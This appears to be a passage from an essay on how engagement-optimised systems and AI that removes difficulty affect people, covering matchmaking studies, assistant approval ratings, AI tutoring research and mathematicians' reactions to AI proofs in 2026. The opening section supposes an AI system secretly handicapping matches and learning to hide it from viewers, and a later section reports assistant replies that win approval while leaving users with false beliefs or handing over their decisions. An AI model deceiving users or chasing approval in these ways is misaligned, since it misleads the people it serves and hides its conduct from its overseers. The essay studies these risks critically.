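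A viewer who knew about the handicap would expect the score to be 1–1 after two games, whoever won the first. Neither game would change either player's chance of winning the match, so all the suspense would come from the deciding game, for a total of 0.5. The handicap therefore raises suspense by a third for viewers who don't know about it and would lower it by a third for those who do.

The handicap also makes skill matter less. A player who wins 70 percent of games without a handicap would win 78 percent of best-of-three matches played that way, but only 70 percent of the handicapped matches. If the system also interferes in the deciding game, the players' efforts may no longer determine who wins.

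Viewers might eventually notice the handicapping, because ten honest matches in a row between equal players would all go to a decider only about one time in a thousand. A system trained to keep people watching might therefore learn to handicap only some matches, which would be harder to detect.

A contest can have handicaps without anyone cheating. Weaker golfers get extra strokes, and better racehorses carry more weight. Everyone knows about these handicaps before the start, and the competitors accept them as part of the rules, so the result still depends on how well they perform.

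Asking more raters wouldn't expose a secret handicap, because a handicapped match can look identical to an honest one on the screen. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a version of the comparison formula in which a feature the rater ignores doesn't affect the choice, so the choice gives no information about how much the rater values that feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu found that a robot learned people's preferences better when it told them which features to focus on. Developers could likewise ask raters to consider whether the system interfered, but developers would first have to record the interference and tell the raters about it.

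Stopping the system from changing anything during play would be simpler. The system could still make matches closer by choosing opponents of similar ability, much as children do when they pick even teams. Nobody has to hold back in such a match, and the result depends on how the players perform.

### What happened when Activision loosened skill matching

Probably the largest field evidence on even matching comes from Call of Duty, a series of shooting games published by Activision. Its matchmaking system gives most weight to connection quality and waiting time, but it also tries to put players of similar skill together. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes an early 2024 test in which the company loosened the skill limits for half of its North American players in *Modern Warfare III* and kept the usual system for the other half. After a month, Activision divided the players into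 ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with similar players under the usual system.

| Measure | Top tenth of players | Other players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning within 14 days | Rose | Fell in all nine groups |
| Quitting during a match | Fell | Rose, for 80 percent of all players |
| Kills per minute | Rose | Fell for the bottom 20 to 30 percent, with no significant change for the next 60 percent |
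| Very one-sided team matches | Rose | Rose |

The return rate fell somewhat in the groups that make up the lower 90 percent of players. The Call of Duty website's statement that 90 percent of players in the test group "did not return at a higher rate than the control group" could be misread to mean that 90 percent of them left. The paper gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and Activision concedes that the effect on returning players "may appear small".

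The results for average players are the most informative. The weakest players got fewer kills, so they may have left because they were doing badly. Average players got about as many kills as before, yet fewer of them came back. One-sided matches had become more common for them too, which suggests that they disliked such matches even when they did no worse overall. This could still be loss aversion rather than a taste for uncertainty.

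The best players seem to have liked the looser matching. They got more kills, quit less and came back more often. When Activision tightened the skill limits, 90 percent of players quit less often, but the change affected highly skilled players negatively, and the company didn't adopt it.

Activision also argues that the best players would lose out eventually. If the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing more and leave too, until today's experts are only average. This is plausible, but a one-month test can't confirm it.

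Activision earns money when people keep playing, and in its paper it defends a system it already used. The test was also imperfect, because friends from different groups could play together and Activision measured players' skill during the test, when the change might already have affected it. The company admits it has no direct measure of fun and relies on signs such as playing time, quitting and player surveys. It says people who report more fun tend to quit less, but it doesn't publish the survey results.

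### Matching players to keep them playing

Some players will have losing streaks even when every match is perfectly balanced. Activision points out that about 3 percent of players will lose five such games in a row. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) asked whether a matchmaker could keep more people playing by preventing some of these streaks. *Management Science* later published the full study.

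Their simplest model has strong and weak players. A strong player always beats a weak one, matches between equals are even, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits. Let W be the number of further rounds that a player who has just won can expect to survive if all matches are even, and let L be the same number for a player who has just lost. The paper's *Online Appendix* gives two equations:

W = 1 + ½W + ½L

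L = ½ + ½W

Someone who has just won is certain to survive the next round, which explains the 1, while someone who has just lost has only an even chance. The solution is W = 5 and L = 3.

Suppose a strong player has just lost and a weak player has just won. If both face equals from now on, the strong player can expect to survive 3 more rounds and the weak player 5, a total of 8. If the matchmaker instead pairs them with each other once and gives them even matches afterward, the strong player wins and the weak player loses, so neither quits. Counting that round, the strong player can expect 1 + 5 = 6 rounds and the weak player 1 + 3 = 4, a total of 10.

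This improvement leaves the weak player worse off. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei show that the best policy in their model always arranges as many such matches as possible, pairing weak players who are in no danger of quitting with strong players who are one defeat away from it. These matches look like contests, but the weak player is certain to lose. A matchmaker that aims to keep people playing can therefore also remove the contest through its choice of opponents, without changing anyone's controls.

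The researchers then fitted more realistic models to games on Lichess, an online chess site. In one set of these models, the chance of quitting depends on how many of the last two to four games the player won. Compared with even matching, the best policy increased total play by 4.3 to 6.6 percent, while random matching reduced it by 2.1 to 6.2 percent. The result for random matching agrees with Activision's test, in which looser matching did worse than fairly even matching. Even matching may therefore keep people playing more than loose or random matching does, but it may not be the best way to do so.

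*Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes an analysis of 5.4 million matches. But the gains were calculated from past games, and nobody on Lichess played under the new policy. In these models, players respond only to their record of wins and losses, so beating a much weaker opponent encourages them to stay as much as winning a close game does. The models therefore can't represent someone who gets bored by easy wins, a weakness they share with a reward model that receives only the word "win".

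Researchers including several at the game company Electronic Arts argued in *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) that fair matches aren't always best for engagement, based on simulations using real player data. *CUPID* (2024) describes a system for team battle games that rearranges players to make the teams fairer and give more people the positions they want. In a live test, players were more active under this system than under ordinary matchmaking, though the test doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fairness.

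### Why staying isn't the same as enjoying

People may keep playing because they are frustrated. In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?* (linxiagong, 2025), a former matchmaking researcher recalls that a sudden win after a losing streak often made players less likely to stay. A system that simply followed the data might therefore prolong losing streaks. The post calls this "rage retention" and says players eventually quit in a rage.

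Some of the players who left after a win may have left because they were satisfied. In Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's simplest model, by contrast, a win always makes people stay longer. If both groups of researchers are right about the games they studied, the best way to keep people playing differs between games, and enjoyment may not explain the difference.

Puzzle games raise the same problem without an opponent. *Personalized Game Design for Improved User Retention and Monetization in Freemium Games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023) reports a 12-week experiment with more than 300,000 players of a free mobile game. The game gave easier puzzles to a randomly chosen group of players whenever they seemed likely to leave. Those players bought less help during the easier rounds, but they stayed longer and spent more overall.

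That is good evidence that easier puzzles kept people playing, but, as with moreish videos, it doesn't show that they were glad they stayed. Starting at level 40, the game also makes people wait five days after every 20 levels unless they pay about a dollar, and some of the extra spending went on skipping these waits. A player might enjoy the easier puzzles, pay to skip the wait, and still wish afterwards that she had stopped at level 40.

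Players may enjoy their matches without endorsing how their opponents are chosen. A chess player might be delighted with a win until she learns that the site chose a weak opponent to stop her from leaving. Another might say he plays to relax and would like more opponents like that. A company could find out whether its players endorse the policy by explaining it and letting them choose between even matches and matches chosen to keep them playing.

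### Approval ratings of AI assistants

People usually rate a chatbot's reply before they know how the advice will turn out. They may also judge the answer without considering how much of the decision they have handed over. These problems limit what a thumbs-up can show, even though it seems more informative than playing time because it expresses the user's opinion.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, looked for conversations in which its assistant, Claude, could weaken people's control over their own lives. They used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations according to three risks:

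- The user could come to believe something false.
- The user could leave a moral judgement to the assistant.
- The user could leave a personal decision or action to the assistant, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, coming to believe something false, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

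The researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't simply that people give higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed signs that users had actually acted on the assistant's words or adopted its moral judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average.

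These results suggest, but don't prove, that people can approve of help they later regret. The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified harm, because they often counted regret as a sign of it. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may really want to defer to an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult letter may be happy to send it.

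The researchers also tested whether training on preferences would encourage assistants to take over. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to do so, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking from a larger number of replies didn't much change how often the chosen reply took over. So the reward model didn't strongly favour such replies, as raw user ratings might have suggested it would, but it didn't correct the problem either.

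The study described in the post *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* gives little direct evidence about whether people miss difficulty. Its definition of harm excludes the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS doesn't count as harmed. A commenter on the post asks how to score good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. A thumbs-up on each piece of advice wouldn't measure that effect, which builds up over many conversations.

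Asking people again a week later would catch some of the regret that immediate ratings miss. It would help less with false beliefs, since most of the users who had adopted them still held them and expressed no regret. Similarly, players who don't know about a handicap could rate a match just as highly a month later, unless somebody told them what the system had done.

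## When AI takes the difficulty out of human activities

A secret handicap changes a contest's difficulty without the players' knowledge, but more often people ask AI to make things easier for them. A chatbot can write a program, prove a lemma or break a cipher within minutes or hours. Whether the person who asked has lost anything depends on why the task was worth doing the hard way.

### Four roles of difficulty

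Suppose four students each spend an evening on the same programming exercise. One needs the program for a physics report, one wants to learn to program, and one simply likes programming. The fourth wants to show an employer that she can do something most people can't. We could distinguish their motives by asking what kind of machine each would accept.

| Role of the difficulty | What the student wants | A machine the student would accept | What is lost if AI does the exercise |
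| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only a cost | A working program | One that writes the program | Nothing |
| Builds a skill | To be able to program | One that teaches programming overnight | The practice |
| Part of the activity | To program | None | The activity |
| Makes success a mark of distinction | To stand out | One that nobody else has | The distinction, even if she does the exercise herself |

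Distinction is unusual because it depends on what other people can do. A student who ignores AI still gets the practice and the fun, but she can't impress an employer with something anyone can now produce in a minute.

Most people who do hard things have more than one of these reasons. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started by taking the differences between consecutive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to the constant n!, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't prove the theorem, but he spent "happy hours" on it and understood the topic much better when he met it in class. If a machine had given him a proof on the first day, he might have missed both the learning and the enjoyment.

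The same task can also be practice for one person and a chore for another. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool at his stage of career and reports using it to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. Baker has had decades of practice at proving theorems, but a first-year student who handed over the same work would miss out on that practice.

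### What happens to skill

Some of the best evidence on learning comes from a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students (Bastani et al., 2025). Students practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers, or with no AI. Then everyone took an exam alone. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) uses the trial to argue that the design of an AI tool matters more than whether students have one.

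The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the students without AI during practice, but 17 percent worse on the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better during practice and about the same on the exam. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the students who got them didn't learn more than those who practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

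Other AI tutors have done better. Brcic and Frljic also cite a 2025 experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates used an AI tutor designed for their physics course. They learned more than twice as much as in a good class with active discussion, and in less time. The two trials don't conflict, because they compared AI with different things. They suggest that an AI tutor can teach well if it is designed to teach.

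Adults can also finish a task without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write code with a library they hadn't used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67 percent. The assistant didn't make the engineers significantly faster. People who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than people who had it write the code, although they may already have been keener to learn.

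Learners are poor judges of how much they are learning. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of university classes in which students who had to work harder learned more but felt they had learned less. A company that trained its AI tutor on students' ratings could therefore end up with one that teaches less effectively.

None of this proves that people are worse off for losing the skill. An engineer who needs an unfamiliar library once may be right not to learn it. The exam in the school trial measured what students could do without AI, which matters less to someone who will always have it. But people need some skill to notice when the AI is wrong, and the students in the trial were supposed to be learning mathematics.

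### What happens to motivation

Even people who don't use AI may feel differently about their effort once they know that AI could do the work. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course in autumn 2025. Twelve valued learning through effort but also felt drawn to using AI to avoid the effort. The thirteenth was doing the coursework only for the grade.

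Seven of the 12 limited their use of AI in ways that fitted their values. The other five used it in ways they thought were bad for their learning. One student routinely pasted screenshots of errors into ChatGPT and used whatever code came back, but said in the same interview that working alone felt good and showed that she had "actually got it".

Eight students felt less accomplished after using AI, and six said knowing about AI made their own effort seem less worthwhile. One student who found coding exciting called it "kind of demoralizing" that an AI could do her work in three seconds. But five students said AI spared them some of the frustration of being stuck, and one of them said he could then get back to working things out.

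The interviewers may have encouraged the gloomier answers by showing each student a one-minute video of AI writing code from a plain description before asking about motivation. There were also only thirteen students, all of whom had volunteered for a little extra credit, so the interviews can't show how common such feelings are. They are better evidence that someone can value effort and avoid it in the same week, which a record of that person's behaviour would not reveal.

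Experiments by Wu and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, test the effect on motivation more directly. In four online studies with more than 3,500 people, participants did one task, such as drafting an email, with or without AI, and then did a different task alone. Those who had used AI for the first task were on average about 11 percent less motivated by the second and 20 percent more bored, but they also felt more in control. People who worked alone on both tasks changed little. The studies measured feelings over minutes, so the boredom may be a brief reaction to the contrast between working with AI and working alone. They don't show whether a year of working with AI makes people care less about their work.

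### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Pure mathematics is an example of AI removing difficulty at the top of a profession. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and in October it released more than 700 others. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work with Claude. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that humans and AI would solve it together around 2050.

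In September Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they describe solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were so hard that solving one required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can understand them. They also point out that supervisors often set problems to develop students' skills.

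The Riemann proof fits the medallists' worry. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When DeepTech reported on it, mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not yet understand how it worked, though they may later. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the objections will look weaker over time. He says mathematicians already accept human proofs too long for one person to absorb, and a "village" of them can study what AI produces.

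Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign the declaration. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve, but he thinks the declaration describes only some mathematicians, those who want understanding above all and solve problems to get it. Others, including Gowers, tend to want understanding because it helps them solve problems. If the declaration is right about what mathematicians want, AI has taken over a means to their goal but not the goal itself. For mathematicians like Gowers, AI is taking over the goal, so his view implies a larger loss than the declaration does.

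Some mathematicians try to avoid this conclusion through how they define mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes theorems as the residue of mathematical work and human understanding as its product. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. On either view, a machine that produces theorems isn't doing all of mathematics, but a student whose thesis problem has just been solved by AI still needs a new one.

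### Challenge, jobs, credit and community

Younger mathematicians have more to lose. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT's mathematics department, reports survey answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through colleagues and group chats, and Brandenberger et al. say it isn't rigorous. People upset about AI may have been more likely to respond. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, so opinions may since have become gloomier.

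The figure doesn't show what these people were afraid of losing. Their comments describe at least four different things:

- One dislikes the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might leave if the job becomes that, which is a loss of challenge.
- Another expects universities to prefer $2,000 worth of AI use to a $40,000 postdoctoral grant, which is a loss of jobs.
- A third had a result ready when another group published it first, using AI. That is a loss of credit.
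- A fourth belonged to a group that had agreed to work on a problem without much AI. A visiting student heard about the problem, had AI solve it, and sent the proof privately to the group's leader. The group lost its project, and presumably some of its willingness to talk to visitors.

These losses need different remedies. More research funding would save jobs but wouldn't make AI-assisted work more enjoyable. Better attribution rules would help with credit, but they wouldn't give anyone back a problem to work on. Better attribution is one aim of the Leiden Declaration, which The Next Web covers in *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

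Fear about jobs could explain the 69.9 percent even if respondents don't value struggle. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 percent of respondents expect AI to make an academic post harder to get. But some comments clearly express a different concern. One person worries less about getting a permanent post than about what use they would be in it ten years from now. Another has published papers that mostly write up proofs found by AI, and says they are good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them".

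A respondent who spent countless hours writing papers before AI now feels that the papers are "cheapened", because AI could probably produce many of them in one attempt. If overcoming difficulty is good in itself, as Hurka and Bradford argue, the papers are as valuable as before, because AI doesn't change how hard they were to write. They just look less impressive to someone reading them today.

### Two hobbies

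These losses are easier to tell apart in hobbies, since few hobbyists risk losing a job. For example, volunteers decompile old video games, which means they reconstruct a game's source code from the finished program. It used to take a team years to finish one game. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked their progress on each game, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community.

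The site's administrator, who uses the name Encounter, designed the progress bars to make the work feel like a game. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), Encounter says that watching the number rise was fun when each fraction of a percent "took real human effort". Now people with AI subscriptions push it up for its own sake, and Encounter calls the result "a hollow numbers game". The bar recorded only results, so it indicated effort only as long as effort was the only way to move it. Once people could move it with AI, it had the same weakness as an outcome-only objective, because it didn't register how the result was achieved.

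Some people in the hobby decompile a game to run it on a new machine, modify it or preserve it rather than for the challenge, and for them the years of work were mostly an obstacle. Encounter accepts that AI, with human guidance and review, can make the work much faster. The sharpest complaint is as much about manners and credit as about lost difficulty. It is aimed at people who copy a half-finished project, have AI complete it, and release a barely working version before the volunteers can release theirs.

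Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes the closure of a public index that dated only from 2024. Volunteers can still decompile games by hand, but they can no longer show their progress on that index.

AI also solved many long-standing ciphers that autumn. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used AI to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. No one had been able to read it for two centuries. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

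Historians benefit because they wanted to read the letters, and the codes were an obstacle. AFP reports that AI has also opened the field to non-specialists, when it once belonged to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. For someone who enjoyed the list as a set of puzzles, most of it is gone. The headline of The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) seems to describe fairly how someone who cares about both the history and the puzzles should feel.

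### Why chess survived

Machines have been better than people at chess for a generation, and people still play it. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Today's best programs have ratings of about 3,600, and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, has about 2,840. If d is the opponent's lead in rating points, the standard formula for a player's expected score is:

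expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

When one side leads by 800 points, the weaker side's expected score is 1/101, or about one point in every hundred games. The comparison is loose because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million registered members in 2025, twice as many as at the end of 2022. Many of those accounts must be idle, and a popular television series and the pandemic had already brought in new players. The growth still shows that an activity can thrive long after machines have made human skill at it unnecessary, though it doesn't show that computers helped chess.

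Chess is less vulnerable to AI than mathematics for several reasons. Nobody needs the result of a chess game, so nobody saves money by having a computer play it. Each game is new, whereas a theorem needs to be proved only once. And players compare themselves with other people, so a stronger program doesn't take away anyone's title. In these ways chess is more like running, which people kept doing after cars were invented.

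Chess also bans computer help during ordinary competitions, though players may study with a program at home, and websites ban people who break the rule. Correspondence chess, where players take days over each move, shows what could happen without it. Its international federation allows computer help. The players still put in a great deal of work, but nearly every game in its top events now ends in a draw, so there is very little uncertainty about the outcome.

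Computers have arguably made chess better to watch. Broadcasts show a bar with a program's estimate of who is ahead, so a beginner can see that a quiet-looking move was a decisive mistake and feel suspense that only experts used to feel. Chess is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that superior machines make human effort pointless, but it does little to address the worry about removing difficulty, because the players have kept the game difficult.

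### What people gain

People who worry about losing challenge can easily undervalue results. Gowers said one of the ten problems OpenAI solved in August was a major one he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Everyone who builds on that result benefits from it, while only a handful of people had a real chance of finding it themselves. In medicine, the people who benefit would outnumber those who lose a challenge by far more. Even Yudkowsky, who thinks challenge is essential to a good life, would accept a cure for cancer.

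AI also removes a lot of difficulty that nobody wanted. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI daily. The scientists estimated that it saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, though people often misjudge how they spend their time. The time saved doesn't seem to have left them short of challenges. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

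Some people need help to reach the interesting difficulty in an activity, because a student who gives up at the first line of an exercise gets no practice from the rest. THE Journal's *Survey* (2025) describes a poll of 1,500 students aged 16 to 18 in the United States, England and Wales, 56 percent of whom said AI could go a long way towards reducing anxiety about mathematics. The students valued being able to ask a question at any hour without feeling lost in a crowded classroom. The poll measured what they thought AI could do, and their exam results might not show the same benefit.

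Yudkowsky combines these points in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for anyone imagining a better world. He recommends clearing away "low-quality drudgery to make way for high-quality challenge". This advice suits a scientist with a long list of untested ideas, but it is less comforting to a mathematician if AI is also better at the high-quality challenge.

### Whether people can simply refuse help

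Having the option to use AI can't make you worse off if the old way of doing things stays as valuable to you as it was before. If you enjoy solving ciphers by hand, for example, you can ignore the AI and keep doing so. In symbols, if the old way is worth v to you and the new way is worth w, you can choose whichever is larger, so you never get less than v. But there are several reasons to think that v sometimes falls once the new option exists.

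Competition is the clearest case. Suppose two young mathematicians want the same job, which is worth 10 to each of them. Each also gets enjoyment worth 3 from working without AI. If both use AI or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the job. If only one uses AI, that person has a 90% chance.

| | The other works by hand | The other uses AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You work by hand | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
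| You use AI | 9 | 5 |

Each person does better by using AI, whatever the other does. So both use it and end up with 5 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had refused. Each was free to refuse, but refusing alone would have left that person worse off.

Some mathematicians may also feel forced to use AI. DeepTech reports that in the survey of mathematicians, more than half of the respondents who use AI in their research don't enjoy it, and about 17 percent of all respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Among those with a subscription, 62 percent pay at least part of the cost themselves. These figures don't prove that they feel forced, since people also pay for dental visits they don't enjoy. But one respondent fears a job market split between those who can afford the best models and those who can't, and others expect employers to demand dozens of hastily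 written papers.

Temptation is a problem even without a rival. The five programming students who used AI against their own values were free to refuse it, but they had to refuse it every evening. If each evening is independent, someone who resists 99 times out of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 evenings without a lapse (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Yudkowsky's extreme case is a world that constantly offers dangerous pleasures, where a single lapse could ruin a life. A single lapse matters less with homework, because a student who gives in one evening can do the work herself the next. The harm comes when lapses become a habit. One student said she was afraid she would fail without AI, even though she knew she would learn more without it.

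Yudkowsky also claims that a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it, even to someone who never uses the shortcut. This fits the students who felt demoralized by AI they weren't using, and the student in Favero and colleagues' paper who said, "I will never be better than AI". It can't be true of every challenge, because marathons still feel real to runners who know they could take a bus, and climbs still feel real to climbers who know about helicopters. A shortcut may hurt more when the task seems to be done for its result. A programming exercise produces a program, so a student can easily feel foolish for spending three hours on one that AI could write. A charity run can seem pointless in the same way.

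If that is the reason, the feeling can change with how people see the task. The student who called AI demoralizing also said she tries to remind herself that the point is learning. Another said there was nothing wrong with AI writing code, but added, "it's just, I want to code too!"

Refusing AI's help doesn't work for people who want to be first. Anyone can avoid reading the solution to Napoleon's cipher and enjoy working on it for a winter, but they won't be the first person to read the letter. A mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh thinks about mathematical ideas without AI, and likewise wouldn't want AI to educate their children. The mathematician still gets to do the thinking, but someone else could use AI to solve the same problem first. According to DeepTech, an Italian who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript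 at about the time the AI proof came out.

So the argument holds for a crossword at breakfast, where nobody is competing, nobody needs the answer, and the puzzle is just as good if a million other people have done it. It weakens as an activity gets closer to a career.

### Whether AI should withhold help

The opposite policy would be for AI systems to refuse to do things that people would be better off doing themselves. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's choices for their own good. An adult who asks for a working program may have a sick child, a deadline and no interest in programming. Replying with a hint instead of the program would make them spend time on a lesson they don't want.

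The objection is weaker for a student on a course, because she enrolled to learn and a tool that withholds answers gives her what she signed up for. Tran and colleagues think their interviews count against the assumption that students need outside limits to protect their learning, because most of the students they interviewed already valued effort. But the five who acted against their values might have welcomed some limits. Holding someone to a rule she would choose on reflection respects her more than the word "paternalism" suggests, though a teacher who assumes she would choose it could be wrong.

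Some limits protect people from one another, so they aren't paternalistic. The two mathematicians competing for a job would both vote to ban AI, since each would rather have 8 than 5. Chess players accept a ban for a similar reason. Mathematicians would find a ban harder to justify, because other people want their theorems and would have no vote. If a proof could lead to a better medicine, patients would lose out so that researchers could enjoy their work.

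Yudkowsky warns against assuming that more choice always helps, but he also thinks that once people are strong enough to hurt themselves without anyone's help, stopping them may be too much interference. As a compromise, he suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the harder its lock should be to open. For homework, that would mean a small delay rather than a refusal.

### Designing help that leaves the right difficulty

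The simplest response is to ask people, "Do you want the answer, or do you want to be able to do this yourself?" The question takes a few seconds, and the reply shows whether the difficulty is just an obstacle or part of what they want to learn. Brcic and Frljic recommend deciding this for each skill rather than each course, since a student may need help with formatting and none with the proof. Their rule of thumb is that AI is being used in the wrong place if it makes the task feel effortless, though they add that busywork also takes effort and teaches nothing.

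Asking people what they want has limits. A tired student will say at midnight that she wants the answer, even if she said the opposite at noon. Being asked every time would also be annoying. A system could instead ask once at the start of a project and let people change their minds, perhaps reminding them of what they said earlier.

Giving hints before answers has the best experimental support, since it removed the harm in the school trial. Brcic and Frljic would go further and keep AI out of a student's first serious attempt and the final test, allowing hints in between. But a tutor that gives hints can do little for students who get the answer from another chatbot. Of the 13 students in Tran and colleagues' course, seven used the assistant that the course provided, and ten used outside tools such as ChatGPT.

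Limits on AI use that people set for themselves avoid paternalism and guesswork about what they want. One programming student used AI only to check his work after he had tried his best. Another thought you had relied on AI too much if you couldn't reproduce the work without it afterwards. The mathematician Pavel Etingof (2026) similarly advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI.

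Seven students kept to limits like these, but several of them had programmed before and so needed less help. A beginner has to resist more often and has less idea of what she is missing. Software could make her limit easier to keep. On Sunday she might tell an assistant to give her only hints until Friday, and it could then make her wait ten minutes before changing the setting. This would be one of Yudkowsky's locks that she could open herself. She could still change her mind on the occasional evening when that was the right decision.

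None of these designs would help the mathematicians much, because their trouble comes from what other people do with AI. They need agreements, and some survey respondents proposed a few. One suggested that journals should reject any paper whose author can't record a lecture explaining it, which would make credit depend on understanding again. The same respondent thinks supervisors should keep giving students small projects that AI could do, and recalls getting a first paper out of a tedious calculation that an older student needed done. A department could easily start doing this now, but it would help students' careers only if hiring committees agreed to count the results.
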